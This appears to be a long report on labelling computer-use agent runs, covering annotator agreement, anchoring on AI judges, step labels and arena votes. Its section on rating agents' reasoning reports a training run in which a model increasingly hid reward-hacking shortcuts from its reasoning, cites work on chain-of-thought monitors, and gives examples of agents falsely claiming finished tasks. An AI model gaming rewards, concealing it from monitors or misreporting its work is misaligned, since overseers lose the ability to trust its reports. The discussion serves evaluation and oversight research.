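AgentRewardBench, the dataset that contains the cereal run, is a large example of whole-run labelling. Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs from agents built on four language models, working on five benchmarks. The tasks ranged from shopping and forum posts to office work in ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage IT and personnel requests. Six experts who research web agents reviewed the runs.

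An expert answered three yes-or-no questions about each trajectory: whether the actions achieved the goal, whether the agent took unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects, and whether it looped through actions that made no progress, such as repeatedly clicking a disabled button. This produced 3,906 labels. The loop question covers one kind of poor conduct, but the scheme has no general process label, so an agent that stopped correctly at a login page would simply count as unsuccessful.

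The annotators settled disagreements by discussion. Their 89.3% agreement about success comes from the GPT-4o agent's runs on WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites. The experts labelled 42.3% of GPT-4o's WebArena runs successful. If both annotators recorded success at about that rate, chance agreement would be 51% and kappa about 0.78.

That is good agreement, but it covers one agent, one benchmark and one of the three questions. Assuming the same for side effects would be risky, because they may be rare enough for raw agreement to be high by chance.

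### How reliable whole-run labels are

Rosset and colleagues tested agreement on outcome and process. They hired annotators through Browserbase, a company that provides browsers for AI agents, to label 106 runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model, on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that uses live websites. The annotators first practised on ten runs with known answers. At least two annotators then labelled each run, and a third broke ties.

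In the first stage, the annotators saw the instruction, the trajectory and the rubric, but not the AI judge's scores or verdict. They gave separate verdicts on the outcome and the process, and points for each criterion. However, the judge had written the rubric, and sharing its criteria may have made the annotators agree more with each other and with the judge.

The table compares their agreement with agreement in other studies of whole runs. The two estimated kappas were calculated by assuming that each annotator marked the same share of runs as successful as in the final labels.

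| Study | Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosset and colleagues, first stage | Outcome, web | 79.6% | 0.57 |
| Rosset and colleagues, first stage | Process, web | 72.8% | 0.45 |
| Lù and colleagues | Outcome, web | 89.3% | About 0.78 (estimate) |
| Wang, Gu and colleagues | Outcome, phone | 88.4% | About 0.77 (estimate) |
| Hu and colleagues | Audit against a rubric, desktop | Up to 98.6% | 0.77–0.88 |

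The Browserbase annotators agreed less about process than about outcome. Their kappa on process fell to 0.36 when Rosset and colleagues converted their point scores into pass or fail at the 0.8 threshold instead of using their direct verdicts. The threshold explains some of the disagreement. The two annotators' scores for the same run differed by 0.21 on average and had a correlation of 0.62, so they tended to rise and fall together but were often on opposite sides of 0.8. A developer who needs a number for training could average the scores instead of applying the threshold.

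The other reason is that the process is harder to label than the outcome. An annotator can label an outcome by looking for an order confirmation, but to label the process they have to decide whether the agent tried hard enough, whether an obstacle was outside its control, and how many points to deduct for a detour.

Even so, people can agree about conduct if the question is narrow enough. Shayegani and colleagues asked whether an agent showed one specific bad tendency in tasks they designed, and reached a kappa above 0.8.

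The studies differ in too many ways to show why the Browserbase figures for outcome are low. Lù and colleagues used researchers who knew the benchmarks and could open the websites. Wang, Gu and colleagues used graduate students who were experienced phone users. Hu and colleagues used ten graduate AI researchers, who could inspect files and other saved data as well as screenshots. The Browserbase annotators were contractors judging live-website tasks from recordings. Explicit criteria cannot fully explain the high agreement in the study by Hu and colleagues, because the Browserbase annotators also had a rubric.

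### What changes when annotators see a judge's verdict

In the second stage of the Browserbase study, each annotator saw the AI judge's verdict, scores and reasoning, and said whether they agreed. Annotators changed 34 of their outcome verdicts, or 16.6%. In 31 of these cases, they switched from success to failure, matching the judge. They also changed 25 process verdicts, 24 of which moved closer to the judge's.

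Raw agreement between the annotators on outcome rose to 82.5%, but kappa fell slightly, from 0.57 to 0.53. The annotators now recorded more failures, so chance agreement also rose, from about 0.53 to 0.63 when calculated from the published figures. Seeing the same reasoning therefore did not improve the annotators' agreement after correction for chance.

The kappa between the judge and the annotators' combined outcome labels rose from 0.39 in the first stage to 0.63 in the second. Rosset and colleagues conclude that their judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but on the Browserbase runs this conclusion relies on the second-stage labels. With the first-stage labels, the judge agrees with people noticeably less than they agree with each other, so it matters a great deal why the annotators changed their minds.

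Rosset and colleagues attribute this to the judge pointing out failures that the annotators had missed. One annotator's comments support this explanation. In a task about maps of Brooklyn neighbourhoods, the agent found the right page and extracted the names of the maps, but never gave the user the list. In another, it had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the filters correctly, but chose a car when a cheaper one was visible in the results. Anyone can check both failures against the recording, but the annotator had at first given too much credit to runs that "looked mostly correct".

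The other explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer you see. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 annotators who assigned themes to quotations from community conversations. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by an AI model. Those who saw suggestions largely adopted them, which significantly changed the overall distribution of labels. They felt more confident than the unaided group but did not work faster. Models also scored significantly higher when the researchers used the assisted labels as the correct answers.

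Anchoring may be weaker for agent runs, because whether a cheaper Porsche is on the screen is less a matter of opinion than which themes a quotation expresses. But some questions about runs are also open to interpretation, such as whether an agent tried hard enough. Anchoring may also grow over a long session, since annotators in *The LLM Effect* (2024) questioned a model's suggested labels at first and became more comfortable with them over time.

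The judge in the Browserbase study was much stricter than the annotators to begin with. The published error rates imply that, of the 106 runs, it failed about 18 that the annotators had passed and passed about 4 that they had failed. Annotators who simply deferred to it would therefore have changed mostly from success to failure, so the one-sided changes do not show that the judge was better at noticing failures.

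By the same calculation, the annotators still passed about six runs that the judge had failed, even after reading its reasons, so they were not deferring to it automatically. Together with the checkable examples, this makes it likely that the judge exposed real failures, but the study cannot show how many of the 34 changes were made for that reason.

An experiment could separate the explanations by having annotators review the same runs twice. It would assign them at random to groups that see different material at the second review:

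| Material at the second review | What a changed verdict would suggest |
|---|---|
| The run again, with nothing added | A second look was enough |
| The screenshots and facts the judge cited, without its verdict | The evidence was persuasive |
| The judge's verdict, without reasons | The annotator deferred to the judge |
| A deliberately wrong verdict with plausible reasons | The annotator deferred without checking the evidence |

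Everyone in the Browserbase study saw the judge's verdict and reasons together. No group looked again without them, so the study can't rule out that some annotators would have found the Porsche without help. To establish which changes were improvements, the experiment would need reference labels from reviewers who had never seen the judge's output and could inspect the websites or saved data.

The deliberately wrong verdicts are especially useful. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes a similar test in which AI judges saw correct, reversed or meaningless labels before giving their own verdicts. With the paper's baseline method, the judges followed the correct labels completely but barely moved towards the reversed ones. If the test had used only correct labels, the judges would have seemed to copy whatever they were shown.

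Anchoring can also make human labels look more reliable than they are. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes a dataset of coding-agent runs for which Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and two people reviewed each draft against the full run. The reviewers' agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94. But both started from the same draft, so they could have accepted the same mistakes even if they were very careful. Having people label a sample without the draft would show how much the draft contributed to their agreement.

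### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Rosset and colleagues also had an expert re-read 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had labelled successful. Under their stricter outcome guidelines, the expert considered 8 of the 30 to be failures. Rosset and colleagues call this a false positive rate of 0.27, although it is a share of the runs labelled successful, not of the failed runs. With only 30 runs, the 95% interval is roughly 14% to 44%. The expert reviewed only runs labelled successful, so the review could lower the benchmark's success rate but not raise it.

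One of the eight was plainly a mistake. The user asked the agent to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a phone screenshot. An annotator could easily miss the difference but would probably accept the correction. Other disagreements in the sample may have come from the change of guidelines, so the result does not show that AgentRewardBench's experts overlooked failures in a quarter of the runs they passed.

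A low kappa can reflect several kinds of disagreement, which have different remedies. If one annotator missed a fact, a better display or a second reviewer will help. If the recording does not contain the fact, the annotators need access to the website or the saved data. In one Browserbase task, the agent listed services for a parcel pick-up point that were normal for the company but did not appear in any screenshot. The annotator first accepted the list, then later decided it went beyond the evidence. A guideline on whether to accept plausible claims that the screenshots do not show would make annotators more consistent, but it would not establish whether the list was true.

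If two annotators know all the facts and still disagree, they may have different ideas of what the user wanted. Suppose both see that the agent booked the right table at the right time, but through OpenTable instead of Resy. One annotator imagines a user who just wants dinner, and the other imagines a user who collects points on Resy. More screenshots will not settle the disagreement. A rule about the user's main intention settles it only by assuming one of these users, and only the person who gave the instruction could say whether that assumption was right.

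An annotation form can separate these cases by asking first what happened and then whether it was acceptable. Annotators who disagree about what happened can check the recording. If they disagree only about whether it was acceptable, the developer can ask the user, rewrite the instruction or keep both answers. Discussing a run until everyone agrees, as the annotators of AgentRewardBench and the phone dataset did, can correct mistakes, but the resulting single label does not show whether anyone had a reasonable objection.

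Sometimes the process label is clearer than the outcome label. In Shayegani and colleagues' task with two scripts in a folder, the instruction does not specify which script to run, so annotators might disagree about which one the agent should have chosen. They can agree more easily that it should have read a script before running it. Rosset and colleagues' guidelines have a similar rule for instructions that lack necessary details. An agent that asks the user for the missing details passes on outcome, while an agent that guesses passes only if the result matches what the user meant.

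## Judging single steps and subgoals

Two runs can have the same process score and need different fixes. One agent may have misread the instruction at the start, while the other did everything right until it clicked beside a button. To tell them apart, someone has to judge individual steps. A step label is a judgement of one action, based on the screens before and after it. Many schemes also divide the task into subgoals that a reviewer can check separately, such as "the cereal is in the cart".

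### What step labels add to a verdict

In one task from OSWorld-Pro, NVIDIA's benchmark of long desktop tasks, the agent has to prepare a quarterly business review consisting of a spreadsheet with totals and a chart, a report with a table of contents, and a slide presentation that reuses the chart. Wang and colleagues divide this task into 13 subgoals. An agent that cannot create the spreadsheet fails at the first subgoal and produces nothing. An agent that fails at the ninth, adding an agenda slide, has already finished the spreadsheet and the report and started the presentation. A pass-or-fail check of the whole task gives both agents zero, while counting completed subgoals gives the first agent 0 out of 13 and the second 8.

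Each subgoal depends on the ones before it, so a low completion rate for the last subgoals doesn't show that they are hard; agents may never have reached them. In the runs that annotators labelled, agents completed 65.3% of the subgoals, tried and failed to complete 11.5%, and never attempted 23.1%.

Step labels also show wasted effort, which a verdict on the whole run does not. Agents spent an average of 6.2 steps on each subgoal they completed and 18.8 on each one that turned out to be impossible.

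### Four questions about one step

An annotator who marks a step as "bad" could mean any of four things:

- **Correctness:** the agent should not have taken this action.
- **Progress:** the action did not bring the subgoal any closer.
- **Feasibility:** no action could have achieved the subgoal, for instance because a file is missing.
- **Cause:** the run failed because of this step.

An agent can act perfectly on a subgoal that the environment makes infeasible. Nobody can judge whether a step caused the run's outcome until the run is over, because the answer depends on the whole run.

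Two invented cases from the cereal task show how the answers differ. In one, the agent opens the shop's filter menu to look for a "cartoon character" filter, finds none and closes the menu. In the other, it puts a more expensive box in the cart, notices the price, removes the box and adds the right one.

| Question | Filter menu that reveals nothing | Wrong box added, then removed |
|---|---|---|
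| Was the step correct? | Depends on the definition | Depends on the definition |
| Did it make progress? | Usually no | No for adding the box, yes for removing it |
| Was the subgoal feasible? | Yes, the agent can still look at the boxes | Yes |
| Did it cause a failure? | Only if the agent later ran out of steps | Only if the agent later ran out of steps |

The answers on progress follow Wang and colleagues' guidelines, which require an observable advance towards the subgoal. Restoring an earlier state counts, so removing the wrong box is progress. Checking something usually does not count unless it reveals a problem that changes what the agent does next. An annotator could argue that finding the menu empty counts, because the agent then turned to the pictures on the boxes.

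Correctness is harder to settle, because researchers define it in incompatible ways. *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025), a benchmark for testing AI judges, bases it on the chance that the run will succeed:

- correct if P(success | after the step) > P(success | before the step)
- incorrect if P(success | after the step) < P(success | before the step)
- redundant if the two are equal

Suppose a developer restarted the agent ten times from the screen before a step and ten times from the screen after it. If six of the first ten runs succeeded and three of the second ten did, the step was incorrect. Annotators have to estimate this difference by eye. By this definition, adding the wrong box is incorrect, since the agent now needs extra actions to repair the cart, and opening the empty menu is roughly redundant. The judgement also depends on which agent continues the task. A strong agent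 would almost always notice the wrong box, so the step barely lowers its chances, while a weak agent might go on to buy it.

*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) judges steps in hindsight instead. Its human-labelled benchmark, CUAStepBench, counts a step as erroneous only if it harms the final result or if a later step uses its wrong result. The agent later removed the wrong box, so adding it counts as correct. The same click therefore gets opposite labels in the two benchmarks because they define errors differently.

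*WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) uses a third definition. OpenAI's o4-mini model grades each step from 0 to 10. It also proposes three alternative actions and lowers the grade if one is clearly better. For example, scrolling down a page is harmless, but it loses points if the answer is already on the screen.

These choices may explain much of the difference in how often steps fail:

| Source | What a step has to do to pass | Share of steps that fail |
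|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, successful runs only | Help, with no clearly better alternative | More than half |
| Wang and colleagues | Make observable progress | 40% |
| Wan and colleagues | Do no lasting harm | About 9% |

The agents and tasks also differ, so the definitions of an error cannot explain the whole gap. But the strictest test produced the highest failure rate, even though all the runs it was applied to had been judged successful. An "error rate per step" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how an error was defined.

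The cause of a failure needs its own label because a run can fail without a wrong click, as the original cereal run did. Wan and colleagues' AI judge labels a failure "false claim" when the agent declares an incomplete task finished and no earlier wrong action caused the failure. If the agent had ordered the wrong box, the judge should attribute the failure to the step where the agent chose it.

### How annotators labelled OSWorld-Pro

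The dataset contains 305 tasks, 2,814 subgoals and 67,264 human labels, which took over 5,000 person-hours to collect. The runs averaged 55 steps, and annotators answered four questions about each step:

1. Which subgoal was the agent working on?
2. Was that subgoal feasible?
3. Did the step make progress on it?
4. Did the step complete it?

The order of the questions matters because if the annotator decides that a subgoal is infeasible, the answers on progress and completion must be "no". Creating a substitute for a missing file does not make the subgoal feasible unless the substitute is a valid replacement, such as the same file from another source. Only the step that first fully achieves the subgoal is marked as completing it. If the agent starts again, only its final attempt counts.

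A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, drafted the list of subgoals for each task before anyone labelled a step. People then corrected the lists and removed tasks with unclear goals, safety problems or subgoals that did not depend on each other. The team of 25 annotators and reviewers came from five countries. Annotators needed a degree and at least six months' experience of labelling computer-use agents, and were not allowed to use language models for the work.

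Wang and colleagues first asked reviewers to read an annotator's labels and comment on them. The reviewers were good at pointing out particular mistakes, but the runs were too long for them to give comprehensive feedback. In the final procedure, the reviewer labels the whole run without seeing the annotator's answers. The platform then highlights the differences, and the reviewer sends the run back if they disagree with the annotator on more than 5% of its steps. This keeps the step labels free of the anchoring that arises when two people start from the same draft, although both still work from the same list of subgoals.

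### Agreement between people, and with a judge

The reviewers' independent labels show how well two people agree and provide a human score to compare with an AI judge. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, at its maximum reasoning setting, was the best judge overall. It received the whole run in one request, including every screenshot and the agent's written reasoning.

| Question about the step | Kappa between two people | Human score | Best judge's score |
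|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal was it aimed at? | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Was the subgoal feasible? | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Did it make progress? | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Did it complete the subgoal? | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The scores are macro-F1, which Wang and colleagues calculated by averaging the F1 scores for the "yes" and "no" labels. This stops a judge from scoring well by always giving the more common answer.

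All four kappas are far above the 0.45 that the Browserbase annotators reached on whether a whole run was well conducted. The questions are narrower, and task selection removed many of the ambiguous instructions that people disagree about. The 0.987 is also partly due to the rules. A step may target only the previous step's subgoal or the subgoal after it, so two people who agree on where the agent changed subgoals will agree on every step in between.

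People agreed less about feasibility and progress, and some of the cases they disagreed on have no obvious answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of a step that adds a function to a program but also introduces a bug. Annotators could disagree about whether that is progress, depending on whether they were thinking of the function or the bug.

The judge's weakness on feasibility is much greater than this ambiguity would explain. Annotators considered the subgoal infeasible on 15.3% of steps and the judge on only 5.1%, so the judge missed at least two thirds of the steps that annotators considered infeasible. It scored 61.9 on feasibility, while a judge that always answered "feasible" would score about 46. With reasoning switched off, the same model marked 9.7% of steps as infeasible and scored 67.5, the highest feasibility score of any judge in the study.

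If a required file is missing and the judge wrongly concludes that the agent could have found it, the judge attributes a fault in the environment to the agent. A developer might then spend weeks improving the agent's search skills when someone only needed to restore the file.

The results for completion are more encouraging. The judge's score of 94.3 slightly overstates its performance, because Wang and colleagues counted a completion label only where the judge had answered the question on progress correctly. The result for whole subgoals is a better guide. The judge correctly assessed whether the agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the human reviewers. A developer can therefore rely on this judge to find out how far an agent got, but it is much less reliable for explaining why the agent stopped.

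The same weakness affects some of the benchmark's published diagnoses, because Wang and colleagues used this judge to analyse 14 models. They report that 39.0% of MiniMax M3's clicks made progress, compared with 78.2% of its keyboard actions. A gap that large probably reflects a real problem with clicking, and the recordings show the model missing buttons it tried to click. But Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by only 3.5 percentage points on clicks, and the judge's progress labels are too unreliable to support a conclusion from such a small difference.

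### Time and cost per label

Dividing 5,000 hours by 67,264 labels gives about 4.5 minutes per label, or 18 minutes per step. The average per task is 16 hours, within the 5 to 20 hours that Wang and colleagues report for one annotator. The published label count leaves out the reviewers' separate labels, so if the 5,000 hours include time spent on those, each label took less time than this. Annotators must still spend most of their time understanding the run, since choosing "yes" or "no" takes a second.

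The best judge labelled all 305 tasks for $249.60, or 82 cents per task and less than half a cent per label. Wang and colleagues do not publish the annotators' pay, but at an assumed $10 an hour, the 5,000 hours of annotation would cost $50,000, about 200 times as much.

A smaller model, GPT-5.6-Luna, cost $15.45 for the same work. It averaged 75.7 on the four questions, compared with 82.0 for the best judge and 95.4 for people. The larger model costs 16 times as much and closes about a third of the gap between GPT-5.6-Luna and people, but almost none of the gap on feasibility.

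Developers could instead have the judge label targets and completion, and ask people only whether the subgoals that the agent attempted but did not complete were feasible. OSWorld-Pro has roughly 320 of these, or about one per task. Nobody has tested this arrangement. People would still have to read part of the run to understand each case, but they would no longer have to label thousands of routine clicks.

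### Labelling key steps or every step

Another way to save time is to label fewer steps. The two benchmarks with incompatible definitions of correctness also made different choices here.

| | CUARewardBench | CUAStepBench |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 272 | 278 |
| Platforms | Ubuntu desktop | Android, Windows, Ubuntu, macOS and web |
| Labelled steps | 346 key steps | All 5,634 steps |
| Bad steps | 164 (47%) | About 500 (9%) |
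| Harmless detours | Mostly left out | Counted as correct |

The Youtu-Agent Team looked for two kinds of key step. A key good action greatly improves the chance of success and is not an obvious choice. An example might be choosing the right option from a confusing menu. A key bad action greatly reduces that chance but looks reasonable, as adding the wrong but similar-looking cereal to the cart might. The annotators mostly skipped redundant steps, because these do less harm and are harder to identify reliably. They also labelled bad steps in successful runs and good steps in failed ones, so a judge cannot do well by giving every step the same verdict as the whole run.

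This is an efficient way to collect difficult cases, with little more than one label per run, but nearly half of the resulting steps are bad, which is unusual. The benchmark's best method, which accepts a step only if several prompts all approve it, has a precision of 81.7% on these steps. False alarms are a bigger problem in an ordinary run, where most steps are fine.

Suppose a judge catches 80% of bad steps and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. On CUARewardBench's mix of good and bad steps, it would flag about 131 bad steps and 18 good ones, so 88% of its warnings would be right. On CUAStepBench's mix, it would flag about 400 bad steps and 513 good ones, so only 44% of its warnings would be right, and a developer checking them would spend more than half the time on good steps.

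Labelling every step avoids this distortion, but CUAStepBench has its own selection effect. Wan and colleagues kept runs on which their AI system was unsure about both success and failure, so the benchmark contains harder cases than a random sample would. They also balanced the runs by length, application and type of task.

The reliability of CUAStepBench's step labels is harder to assess. One annotator checked every label twice, and two people reviewed the cases flagged by an AI audit. An independent expert then judged all 278 runs without seeing the labels and agreed with 80.9% of the verdicts on success. But the expert did not label the steps, so there is no figure comparable to OSWorld-Pro's kappas. The hindsight rule could make agreement harder, because the annotator has to trace a mistake's effects through the rest of the run.

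Labeling only key steps may be enough to find an agent's weaknesses. But to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes, or how often a judge raises false alarms, a developer needs labels for every step or for a random sample of steps.

### Rating the agent's written reasoning

So far the labels have concerned actions, but some viewers, such as Desmond and colleagues', also let reviewers rate the agent's thoughts.

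Rating an agent's reasoning and actions separately helps with debugging. If the agent writes "I will press 'Place order'" but clicks an empty part of the page, it planned the right step but missed the button. If it writes "the cereal is in the cart, so the purchase is complete" and stops, the error is in its reasoning, and more accurate clicking would not fix it. An agent can also do the right thing for a bad reason, such as choosing the cheapest cereal only because it came first in the list. A label for the action alone would miss this, and the agent would fail once the cheapest cereal was no longer first.

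Problems arise when a developer uses these ratings as a reward. Suppose a reviewer gives a low rating to the thought "I'll skip the checkout, since a full cart will look finished". The agent can avoid the penalty by going through the checkout, or by leaving out the sentence and still stopping at the cart. If the reward depends on the text, training can reinforce either response, and the second is much easier for the agent.

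Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), includes figures that show this happening. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the model's written reasoning affected its reward. The model sometimes took shortcuts that amounted to reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the task as intended. The share of these shortcuts that it took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

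Over the same run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. Someone who monitored only the model's words would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end, and the undisclosed ones would have risen from 11 to about 46.

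In a comparable run where the reasoning no longer affected the reward, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate. Letting the reasoning affect the reward therefore probably caused the change. However, the evidence comes from one small run and one comparison, and the model still disclosed most of its shortcuts. Rewarding good thoughts could have a similar effect, such as teaching an agent to write "I have checked the confirmation page" without checking it, but these figures do not show whether it does.

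OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) gives some evidence for using reasoning in the reward. In its experiments on coding tasks, a second model read an agent's reasoning to detect reward hacking. Adding this monitor to the reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents when the optimisation was light. The paper also reports that reading the reasoning can expose far more hacking than watching actions and outputs alone, so a developer who trains against the reasoning risks losing one of the best ways to notice that something has gone wrong.

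Developers can also apply this pressure by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the reward. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Human reviewers may also rate a doubtful click more generously when they see a persuasive thought next to it. If that rating becomes a reward, training favours persuasive writing, even though reviewers were asked to rate only the action. Most trajectory viewers show thoughts and actions side by side, which suits debugging but is risky for collecting rewards.

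One remedy is to have reviewers work in two passes. They would first label the actions from the instruction and the screenshots alone, and only these labels would go into the reward. The interface would then show the agent's reasoning, and reviewers could comment on it for the developers. Without the reasoning, it is sometimes hard to tell which subgoal a click was aimed at, but the next screen should still show whether the click made progress.

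## Choosing the better of two runs

A preference is a judgement that one of two or more trajectories is better. Suppose two agents both buy the right cereal, but one takes 12 steps while the other takes 40 and signs the shopper up for a newsletter. Both runs get the same outcome label, though almost any shopper would choose the first. Preferences can also distinguish between failures. For example, an agent that puts the cereal in the cart without ordering it has got further than one that never finds it.

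The person choosing needs no rubric and does not have to decide how many points to deduct for signing the user up for a newsletter. This suits requests with no single right answer, such as making a set of slides look more professional. But a preference only shows which run is better, and both may have failed. An agent that puts cereal in the cart without checking out is better than one that never finds it, but neither has bought the cereal. A developer also needs an outcome label to know whether the better run is good enough to use.

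### How Computer Agent Arena collects votes

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Agent Arena*, describe a website where people set tasks for two agents and choose between them. A session works as follows:

1. The user picks Windows or Ubuntu and sets up the desktop, either from a prepared starting point or by uploading files and opening websites.
2. The user writes an instruction.
3. Two unnamed agents, drawn at random, carry it out at the same time on identical virtual machines. Each has at most 50 steps and may ask the user questions.
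4. The user watches the two recordings side by side. They show the screen before and after each action, with marks for clicks and typing.
5. The user votes for one agent or a tie, and marks each run as correct, partially correct or wrong.
6. The site reveals which agents they were.

In one session, the user asked the agents to password-protect a PDF and check the protection by reopening the file. The user marked Claude 3.7 Sonnet correct and ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5 partially correct, and voted for Claude.

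The team collected 3,418 votes from unpaid visitors and paid online workers. After removing duplicates, off-topic requests, broken sessions and the weakest agents, they kept 2,201 votes covering 12 agents. Each comparison cost about $1.24, including $0.72 for the models and $0.50 for the voter.

### From votes to a ranking

A vote compares two agents, but a leaderboard has to put all 12 in order. For this the team used the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The model gives each agent a strength β and assumes that

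P(A beats B) = e^βA ÷ (e^βA + e^βB) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(βA − βB))

The predicted win rate depends only on the difference between the two agents' strengths. If A wins 70% of its contests with B, the odds are 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.33, and the difference in strength is the natural logarithm of 2.33, or 0.85. Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale, where Elo = 1000 + 173.7β, so a difference of 0.85 is about 147 points. If B also wins 70% of its contests with a third agent, C, the differences add up to 1.69, and the model predicts that A will beat C 84% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared directly.

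A program then searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely, counting a tie as half a win for each side. About a third of the votes were ties, including those where the user thought both agents were bad. A tie therefore affects the ratings in the same way whether both agents succeeded or both failed, and the ratings would not change if every agent became equally worse.

The model also uses a single number to describe each agent's ability. An agent that is excellent with spreadsheets but poor at shopping gets a middling rating, which doesn't predict well how it will compare with other agents on either kind of task.

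Ratings based on few votes are imprecise. Kovuru and Jannu (2026) calculate in *CoArena* that after n contests between two agents, the 95% margin of error on the gap between their ratings is at least 681 ÷ √n Elo points. That is at least 68 points after 100 contests and 22 after 1,000.

### How the ranking differs from benchmarks

The table shows seven of the 12 agents. All date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is useful mainly as evidence about the method.

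| Agent | Elo rating | Runs marked correct | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 52.0% | 416 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 52.3% | 507 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 49.9% | 533 |
| Operator | 1064 | 37.4% | 511 |
| CoAct-1 | 1043 | 41.8% | 110 |
| GPT-5 | 1002 | 34.3% | 108 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 829 | 11.8% | 377 |

Even the top-rated agent failed to fully satisfy its users in almost half of its runs. Its lead over the second agent is also doubtful, because the gap is only 27 points and, by Kovuru and Jannu's rule, each rating has a margin of error of roughly 30. Wang, Wang and colleagues, however, report that the two agents' error ranges do not overlap.

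Some arena results differ greatly from benchmark results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat UI-TARS-1.5 and Operator in the arena but trailed both on two web benchmarks, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. CoAct-1, which can write and run code as well as click, had a reported record score of 60.1% on OSWorld but came fifth in the arena. Its arena score is based on 110 votes and has a margin of error of about 65 points either way, so its true rank could be anywhere from third to eighth, but it is still well short of the top two.

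Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute these reversals partly to a broader range of tasks and partly to voters' interest in how an agent carries out a task. Their data favour the first explanation. If voters cared a great deal about how agents carry out tasks, the ranking by votes would differ from the ranking by correctness, but the two are nearly the same. The tasks, however, were very different from the benchmark's. A model compared 1,000 of them with OSWorld's tasks and classed 79% as dissimilar. UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the rest.

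The display may also have put CoAct-1 at a disadvantage. When its code failed, the screen recording did not show the error, and voters might also have missed something the code did well.

Operator is the main exception, ranking sixth by correctness but fourth by votes. The team observed that it asks for clarification when an instruction is vague, which may be one reason for the difference. Across the arena, agents won most often when they asked one or two questions, and less often when they asked none or many.

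Speed had little effect on which run users preferred. When users marked both runs correct, the preferred run had taken on average only 1.15 fewer steps and 1.93 fewer seconds, and the team found no consistent preference for the quicker agent.

### Ties and disagreements

Three annotators independently labelled a sample of 100 trajectories from the arena. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (on the same scale as kappa), was 0.72 on preferences and 0.78 on correctness. They therefore agreed no more on which run was better than on whether a run was correct.

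Ties seem to cause much of the disagreement. In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) collected 109 votes on five models in a smaller arena for web agents, then showed 25 of the pairs to new voters. The new voters' majority choice matched the original vote 63.2% of the time. Excluding ties raised this to 100%, and raised agreement between individual voters from 57.6% to 83%. People mostly agreed on which agent did better, but not on how much better it had to be to win the vote rather than tie.

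An arena could therefore raise agreement by making people choose, but the votes would no longer show whether both runs were good or both were unusable. Anupam and colleagues discarded votes that both agents were bad because they wanted to measure partial progress. Discarding them is reasonable for ranking agents but would mislead anyone deciding whether to use one.

### CoArena's changes

CoArena, which Kovuru and Jannu described in September 2026, follows the same basic plan, but an entrant can be a single model or a team of models. Voters see both recordings, both closing messages and any files the agents produced. They can choose a side, call a tie, mark both runs unacceptable or decline to vote. "Both unacceptable" counts as a tie in the ratings, but the site stores it separately so it can count how often both agents failed.

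Several rules are meant to keep careless or partial votes out:

- Three people judge a random sample of the pairs, so that the site can measure agreement.
- If anyone else votes on a task, the vote of the person who submitted it does not count.
- The site removes votes that people cast faster than they could have read the results.
- People who habitually vote for the left-hand side have less influence on the ratings.

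CoArena also publishes a range of ranks for each agent, such as "1 to 2", instead of a single rank. In Kovuru and Jannu's worked example, five agents have 80 to 87 contests each, which is enough to separate the best agent from the bottom two but not from the runner-up.

The 211 votes in that example are invented. Kovuru and Jannu report no real votes, no findings about agents and no comparison with benchmarks, so their paper describes how the arena should work but doesn't show whether its ranking is any better. Their company, Coasty, also has a stake in the results because it makes its own computer-use agent, according to its page at Y Combinator, a start-up investor. Publishing the votes would let outsiders check the ranking.

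### Why long runs are harder to compare

A voter has to watch two runs instead of one. In the repeat study by Anupam and colleagues, people took an average of 57 seconds to choose. An *OSWorld 2.0* run has about 318 tool calls, so at five seconds per call, a careful voter would need about 53 minutes to watch both runs. A single preference is little information for that much time, but the form can also collect outcome labels, as Computer Agent Arena's does.

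Watching only the start of each run is not a good substitute for watching the whole run. Wang, Wang and colleagues cut 100 pairs down to their first 15 steps and had three annotators vote again. The new ranking correlated with the original at 0.71. Some of the difference may come from using different voters, but an agent that starts well can still lose.

Long runs also make it harder to define "better". One agent might finish the spreadsheet and never start the slides, while the other does half of each. Voters then have to decide how much each part is worth, and two voters may decide differently without saying so.

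A tired voter may also rely on the closing message. Suppose the agent in the original cereal run, which stopped at the cart, had written "I bought the cheapest matching cereal", while a second agent stopped at the same point and wrote "The cereal is in your cart, but I have not placed the order". The second agent is better because the shopper knows what is left to do, but someone who read only the messages would vote for the first.

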